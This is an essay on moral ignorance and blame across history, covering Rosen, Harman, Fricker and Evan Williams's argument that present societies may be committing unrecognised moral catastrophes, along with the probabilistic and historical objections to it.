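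Instead of Rosen's view, she proposes that we have a moral duty to believe the moral truths that bear on our actions. She suggests that someone who holds a false moral belief often does so because he does not care enough about what matters. On her view, he can be to blame even if he thought hard, listened to his opponents and followed every rule of careful inquiry. One of her examples is a man from a Mafia family who believes he owes nothing to outsiders and kills a shopkeeper who will not pay for protection. She accepts that he was unlucky to grow up where he did, but thinks this bad luck made him a bad person in some respects.

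She argues that we may blame someone for failing to think of something, though this may seem unfair. In her example, a person smells a gas leak during a blackout and lights a match to find the way out. He could have realised the danger, even though no particular step would have guaranteed that he did, and we may still blame him for not realising it.

She makes an exception for someone whose false moral belief comes from a factual error that is not his fault, so the difference between factual and value errors also matters for blame. If the Salem jurors could not have known better about witches, they have an excuse, because their belief that the prisoners were murdering children by magic showed no lack of concern for human life. Martínez Vegazo does not have this excuse, because he knew that he was attacking people who had not attacked Spain.

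Elizabeth Harman admits that she has not given an independent argument for her view. Its main support is that, if it is right, the people we ordinarily want to blame are to blame. Rosen's example of a father in 1952 is awkward for her view, because the father loved his daughters and had never heard anyone question his plans for them. But her view explains why ignorance seems a better excuse for the woman with the cyanide than for the slave owner, which Rosen's argument does not.

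### Blame across the centuries

Fricker agrees with Rosen that innocent ignorance removes blame, but thinks he counts almost all ignorance as innocent. She separates ignorance that comes from a person's time or culture from ignorance that is merely his own. Her example is a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys. He was not a sadist or deceiving himself, and like nearly everyone around him, he thought caning was a proper part of discipline. Fricker thinks he did wrong, but that we should not blame him, because he met the ordinary moral standards of his day. She would blame a schoolmaster today who could not see that caning is wrong when everyone around him could.

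People who see a wrong that their contemporaries miss are more to blame if they commit it. A schoolmaster who privately recognised that caning was brutal but carried on would be blameworthy, though his peers would not. By this standard, Jefferson and Patrick Henry deserve more blame than neighbours who had never doubted slavery, harsh as that may seem, because both men knew what they were doing to people and continued.

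Fricker proposes a milder judgment, which she calls moral-epistemic disappointment, for people who fell short only because they kept thinking in the ordinary way of their time while others were beginning to see better. Martínez Vegazo may be one of them. The friars had been condemning such wars for two decades when he fought in Peru, but most of his comrades do not seem to have listened. The Nazi killers have less claim to this milder judgment, because the idea that one may shoot children was new to them.

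Her boundary is vague, as she admits. She leaves open whether a teenager raised among gangs on a housing estate belongs to a culture that could excuse him. It is also hard to see why she excuses a schoolmaster whose whole society misled him but blames one who approves of caning because his own teachers beat him as a child. Neither man chose what formed his opinions. She calls this moral luck, but that does not explain why only one of them is to blame.

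### One conqueror, many verdicts

The table assumes that Martínez Vegazo was sincere.

| View | Did he do wrong? | Is he to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| His own convictions decide | No | No |
| His society's standards decide | Unclear, since Spaniards disagreed | Only if he broke those standards |
| Gilbert Harman | Yes, by standards he shared with his critics | Leaves this open |
| Zimmerman | Only if his evidence counted against the war | Only if he is also to blame for his ignorance |
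| Abelard | His deed was bad | No |
| Aquinas | Yes | Yes, if he had a duty to know the law he broke |
| Bayle | Yes | Perhaps, if he was at fault for his belief |
| Rosen | Yes | Only if he once knowingly avoided the truth |
| Wolf | Yes | Less, if he was unable to see the truth |
| Elizabeth Harman | Yes | Yes |
| Fricker | Yes | Probably not, but he is a disappointment |

The existence claim fails completely only if a person's own convictions settle what is right. If society's standards settle it, many of the usual examples no longer count as wrongdoing. Zimmerman's view excludes the cases in which the evidence supported what the person did. Both views still leave some sincere people in the wrong, and the remaining views differ over how much blame such people deserve. Anyone who rejects the claim because the conquerors "could not have known better" has therefore given a reason to blame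 them less, not a reason to think they did no wrong.

The clergy of Peru required restitution even from a conqueror who had honestly thought the war just, because he held what belonged to someone else, whether or not he was to blame.

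## Do the past cases tell us anything about our own society?

The conquerors who made restitution in Peru learned from friars, within their own lifetimes, that they might have done a great wrong in good faith. Evan Williams thinks that people in today's liberal democracies are probably also doing great wrong without realizing it. The existence claim, that some sincere people have committed great wrongs, can't show this, because such people may be rare and we may not be among them. Williams therefore gives two further arguments, one from the record of past societies and one from the number of ways a society could be going wrong today.

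### The inductive argument

Most societies have committed grave wrongs without knowing it, and we are in much the same position as they were, so we are probably doing the same. To support this, Williams challenges readers to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, did not fight needless wars or exploit foreigners, and did not routinely torture criminals or prisoners. He doubts there is one. The Romans thought themselves civilised because, unlike the barbarians, they had abolished human sacrifice. This was progress, but they still crucified people and owned slaves.

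He also finds it suspicious that his own generation would be the one to get morality right. His parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. Some generation may eventually get everything right, but it will probably have been raised by parents who, unlike his, got nearly everything right.

The challenge is looser than Williams's definition of a moral catastrophe, which requires harm close to death or slavery. A city that only barred a religious minority from public office would fail the challenge without having done anything so terrible. The word "unknowingly" is a bigger problem. Most large societies of the past plainly did dreadful things, but not always unknowingly. Patrick Henry knew that slavery was wrong, the Spanish monarchs suspected that their wars might be, and some German policemen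 shot Jews without believing it was right. Williams could answer that it is enough if most members of a society saw nothing wrong, as Jefferson reported of the older Virginians. That may often have been true, but a list of atrocities doesn't show what most people in those societies believed.

### The disjunctive argument

Williams asks activists to imagine that all their favourite causes have succeeded. He thinks that society would probably still be doing something terrible, because it could be wrong about who matters morally, what harms them, how to punish, or what it owes to strangers and later generations. He looks for possible mistakes that would wrong about a million people a year, roughly the rate at which the Nazis killed Jews. If a fetus has the same right to life as an adult, abortion in the United States is a wrong on that scale. Americans slaughter about a hundred million pigs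 a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, killing those pigs is as bad as killing a million people. A blog post restating his paper adds other candidates, including falling birth rates and the treatment of digital minds.

Suppose we consider 15 independent practices and are 95 per cent confident of each one that it is not catastrophically wrong. Our confidence that none of them is catastrophically wrong should then be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. We should therefore think it slightly more likely than not that at least one is, even though we are confident about each individually.

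Williams considers these figures conservative because a full list would be longer, some errors are more than 5 per cent likely, and many exclude each other. For example, a punishment cannot be both too harsh and too lenient. Mutual exclusion makes little difference, however: if 14 of the 15 errors formed seven such pairs, our confidence that everything was acceptable would fall only from 46 to 45 per cent.

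The confidence we start with matters far more. If we are 99 per cent confident in each practice, we should be 86 per cent confident in all 15, and it would take 69 such practices to make a catastrophe more likely than not. A reader with that much confidence can avoid the conclusion that a catastrophe is probably taking place, although Williams writes that the only escape from his reasoning is some systematic reason why moral catastrophes are impossible.

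Linch (2019) notes in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe (Summary)*, an outline that circulated in the effective altruism movement, that the calculation also assumes our chances of being wrong about each practice are independent. A society that is wrong about one practice is probably more likely to be wrong about others, because it formed its opinions about them in the same way. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that our moral thinking is badly flawed, in which case each practice has a 41 per cent chance of being catastrophic, and a 90 per cent chance that it is mostly sound, in which case each has a 1 per cent chance. Overall, each practice still has a 5 per cent chance of being catastrophic, but we should now be 77 per cent confident that all 15 are acceptable.

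| Assumption about the 15 practices | Confidence that all are acceptable | Chance that at least one is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence in each, errors independent | 46% | 54% |
| 99% confidence in each, errors independent | 86% | 14% |
| 95% confidence in each, errors correlated as above | 77% | 23% |
| 95% confidence in each, all right or all wrong together | 95% | 5% |

If a society's moral errors are correlated, it is less likely that any of its practices is catastrophically wrong, but if one is, more of the others are likely to be wrong too. With 95 per cent confidence that each practice is not a catastrophe, the average number of catastrophes is 0.75 whether or not the errors are correlated. In the example, a society with flawed thinking would have about six at once on average. Rome fits this pattern, with its slavery, crucifixions and wars of conquest.

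In online discussions of the argument, critics fairly object that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. Someone who will give 5 per cent to almost anything can reach any total by making the list longer, or by splitting one worry about punishment into five. The calculation can also be done in reverse. To be consistent, a person who begins 90 per cent confident that his society is committing no catastrophe must be, on average, more than 99 per cent confident that each of 15 independent practices is not catastrophic. If he is less confident than that, he has to revise some of his opinions, but the calculation doesn't show which ones.

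History gives someone who is nearly certain of his moral views some reason to be less confident. Sepúlveda would presumably have said he was almost certain that the king could lawfully make war on the Indians. If people have often been nearly certain of such things and wrong, near-certainty is weak evidence of being right. The disjunctive argument therefore depends partly on the inductive one, although Williams presents them as separate reasons for concern.

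### Are past societies a fair sample?

The societies in Williams's sample are related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent societies would. Sepúlveda took the idea of natural slavery from Aristotle, Palacios Rubios relied on Roman law for his theory of just war, and American slaveholders quoted the same Bible as earlier Christians who had kept slaves.

A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helps show how much shared ancestry between past societies matters. Someone who starts with no idea how common a thing is, and finds it in all of *n* independent cases, should expect it in the next case with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If all twenty of twenty independent societies were guilty of great wrongs, the probability that the next one is guilty would be about 95 per cent. If shared ancestry leaves only three independent cases, it would still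 be 80 per cent. At least some cases are separate, since the Aztecs practised human sacrifice long before they met a European. Shared ancestry may even make the sample more relevant to us, because we descend from many of the same societies and may have inherited their mistakes.

But Laplace's rule works only if the next case comes from the same pool as the others. In his Philosophical Disquisitions essay, Danaher considers this the more vulnerable premise of the induction, though he thinks it would be arrogant to suppose that we have reached a final understanding of morality. A critic can grant that and still argue that modern democracies protect dissent, test claims scientifically and care about more people than most past societies did, so they are less likely to commit a catastrophe or will notice it sooner. Some evidence supports this, such as the effect of Salazar's report on the Spanish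 Inquisition.

These advantages work better against factual errors than against value errors, because an investigator can show that nobody ruined a harvest by magic but can't measure how much a pig's pain matters. Moral concern has widened, but it has not reached everyone who might deserve it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) write that farming gives tens of billions of animals a year lives of misery, perhaps enough to outweigh most of the gains in human welfare. They also point out that the present looks catastrophic from many moral positions. Opponents of abortion count more than 70 million abortions a year, socialists see extreme inequality, and religious believers see most of humanity following the wrong faith. Free debate has not ruled out all of these positions, although they can't all be right.

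Anyone who thinks we are the exception should be able to explain why. *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error*, a philosophy paper, argues that the explanation must not apply equally well to the people we think were mistaken. In its example, Suzy sees a stick in an aquarium and believes it is bent. She can ignore one person who disagrees if a thousand agree with her, but if ten thousand people with normal eyesight disagree, she can no longer defend her belief just by saying that eyesight is reliable.

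Religion and class interest may have shaped our values as much as our ancestors', so it is not enough to say that these influences misled them. On the paper's account, belief in human equality grew out of the Christian idea that all souls are equal before God, and it may have served lower and middle classes who feared authoritarian rulers. But the two sides are not equal, since slaveholders profited from believing in slavery, whereas Edward Coles gave up a fortune in slaves because he thought slavery was wrong. We have a better explanation for some of our beliefs than for others, but this does not assure us that our society has generally escaped the errors of the past.

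### Judging the past by present values

The inductive argument depends on judging past societies guilty by present standards. A thirteenth-century inquisitor could make a similar list of societies that had let heresy spread, and ours would be on it. A character in Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) explains that if people measure progress only by how close others came to their own views, even a random walk will seem to have led steadily upward to them.

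In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, Schwitzgebel (2025) makes the idea more precise by imagining 26 values, labelled A to Z, each of which a society can hold to any degree from −1 to +1. One society might rate racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. If all these values drift at random, every generation will still find its ancestors' values worse than its own. The long list of societies we judge guilty would then show only that their values differed from ours.

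The philosopher Michael Huemer denies that the drift is random. In a passage that *Testing Moral Progress* quotes, he says that attitudes to war, slavery, torture, women's suffrage and much else have moved in the same direction for centuries, and that the changes fit one coherent outlook. A character in the dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) replies that the West has been giving up colonies for fifty years but spent the previous five hundred acquiring them. She suggests that in 1750 Huemer would have concluded that history tended towards colonialism.

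A long trend in values could also have causes other than moral progress. One reader of Schwitzgebel's post pointed out that a random walk with momentum, which tends to continue in its current direction, would look like progress. Another suggested that the spread of capitalism might push values in one direction without making them better. Schwitzgebel proposes surveying many cultures over centuries to see whether they return to certain values after abandoning them, and whether values mostly change in one direction. He thinks this would be hard to do well.

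But random drift would not reassure anyone who believes that some values are correct. Suppose the correct point on each of the 26 scales is well away from the ends, and a society is right on a scale if it comes within 0.2 of that point. A society placed at random would have a one in five chance of being right on each scale, and less than a one in a billion billion chance of being right on all of them. Not every error would be catastrophic, since a mistaken view about sexual purity might do little harm. Still, the hindsight objection removes much of Williams's evidence but gives us no reason to think our own values are right.

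His argument works only if our values are good enough to recognise the great wrongs of the past but not good enough to rule out great wrongs now. This assumption is coherent and fairly modest. Roman values were like this, since the Romans condemned human sacrifice but kept slaves.

The objection threatens the existence claim much less, because that claim depends on only one verdict and we can choose the safest. Almost every moral tradition condemns shooting children, as happened at Józefów. The inductive claim depends on verdicts about dozens of societies. Some of these will concern practices on which our descendants may disagree with us, and it is hard to know which ones.

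### If sincere conviction is unreliable

The inductive argument also seems to undermine itself. It uses history as evidence that people's moral convictions are unreliable, but our belief that slavery and conquest were wrong is itself a moral conviction. If we stop trusting that belief, we can no longer argue from a history of great wrongs.

This objection doesn't defeat the existence claim, because sincere people have disagreed about matters of life and death. Aquinas defended the execution of stubborn heretics, and Castellio opposed it. If Castellio was right, sincere persecutors killed people for nothing, and if Aquinas was right, tolerant societies have let heretics lead their neighbours to eternal misery. Unless relativism is true, sincere people on one side or the other supported something terrible, and we can know this without trusting our own opinion about heresy.

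Disagreement among societies only partly supports the inductive claim. Societies have held so many incompatible views that most of them must have been wrong about something, but a society can be wrong without being guilty of a catastrophe. To count catastrophes, we have to use our own convictions to decide who was wrong in each case.

We don't need every verdict about past societies to be right. Suppose we judge twenty of them and each verdict has an 80 per cent chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, we can be more than 99 per cent sure that most of the verdicts are correct. But our verdicts all rest on the same basic values, so if we are wrong about one of those values, we may be wrong about many of the societies at once.

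We have reason to trust some convictions more than others. The belief that slavery is wrong has survived two centuries of public argument and is supported by the testimony of former slaves, whereas Southern legislators protected the opposite belief by banning antislavery pamphlets and keeping slaves from learning to read. That difference is a reason to trust the first belief over the second. By the same reasoning, a belief that nobody has seriously challenged has not earned the same trust, however obvious it seems.

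### Can a society prepare for mistakes it cannot see?

People often deal with uncertainty by playing safe, for example by giving up meat in case animals matter. Williams thinks this will not work for a whole society. Fighting fewer wars might mean abandoning oppressed people to tyrants, and money spent on preventing one possible catastrophe can't be spent on preventing another. A society also can't guard specifically against a mistake that no one has thought of.

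Williams recommends learning faster instead, about both morality and facts. To stop killing dolphins in fishing nets, for example, a society might need a philosopher to show that self-aware animals deserve protection, a scientist to show that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer to design a safer net. They would have to combine their knowledge and then persuade the fishermen or the legislature. Williams thinks this kind of progress could justify sacrifices as large as those of a war. He is willing to consider lower living standards, less privacy, and a health service that puts keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the old.

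Williams's other remedy is flexibility, so that a society can act on what it learns. He wants governments to save for moral emergencies as they stockpile for military ones, because abolishing a bad practice and compensating its victims may be expensive. He also recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to renew them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to keep the southern states in the Union. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and blocked any later amendment restoring that power.

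Flexibility would help when people know a practice is wrong but continue it because stopping is hard, a problem that learning cannot solve. Patrick Henry already knew that slavery was wrong, and he might have freed his slaves if living without them had been less inconvenient.

Danaher accepts that we may be in a catastrophe but thinks the remedies could cause one. If we might be wrong about almost anything, we might also be wrong about how to learn. People may be biased towards certain moral errors, which an open market in moral ideas would spread faster. Flexible institutions would help moral revolutionaries as well as reformers, and revolutionaries have led some societies to ruin. Danaher notes that rigid constitutions are partly meant to stop them.

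Some of the historical cases support him. Eugenicists thought they were applying the latest science for the good of future generations. Within about a decade, Germany stripped Jews of legal protection and began to murder them, and slower institutions might have saved many lives. Linch, commenting in 2021 on the earlier summary, worried at least as much about societies doing horrifying new things in the name of good as about societies improving too slowly. Good causes are also hard to recognise at the time. The Root's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* observes that contemporaries could not easily tell movements like abolition, which later generations saw as common sense, from movements like Prohibition, which they saw as misguided.

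Danaher also considers a milder reading of Williams, in which we know some moral truths securely. He thinks we should then use those truths to limit reform, which would make the remedies more conservative than Williams expects. His own candidate for such a truth is that reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness, since he thinks we know more about what makes people suffer than what makes them happy. This principle would make factory farming a high priority for reform, but it would count against asking old people to go without care for the sake of progress.

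Williams concedes that later generations might have to reverse the most extreme measures, but he thinks these may be justified anyway. A better defence is that some remedies are less risky than others. A law that expires after ten years can do less lasting damage than a permanent one, and research into what animals feel threatens nobody's freedom. But *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, a review of MacAskill's book on future generations, points out that even flexibility is a value people may come to regret.

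The Corwin Amendment also illustrates how hard it is to choose the right amount of flexibility. Both houses of Congress passed it, and it failed only because too few states ratified it. If Congress could have amended the Constitution on its own, the amendment Williams cites as a warning would have taken effect.
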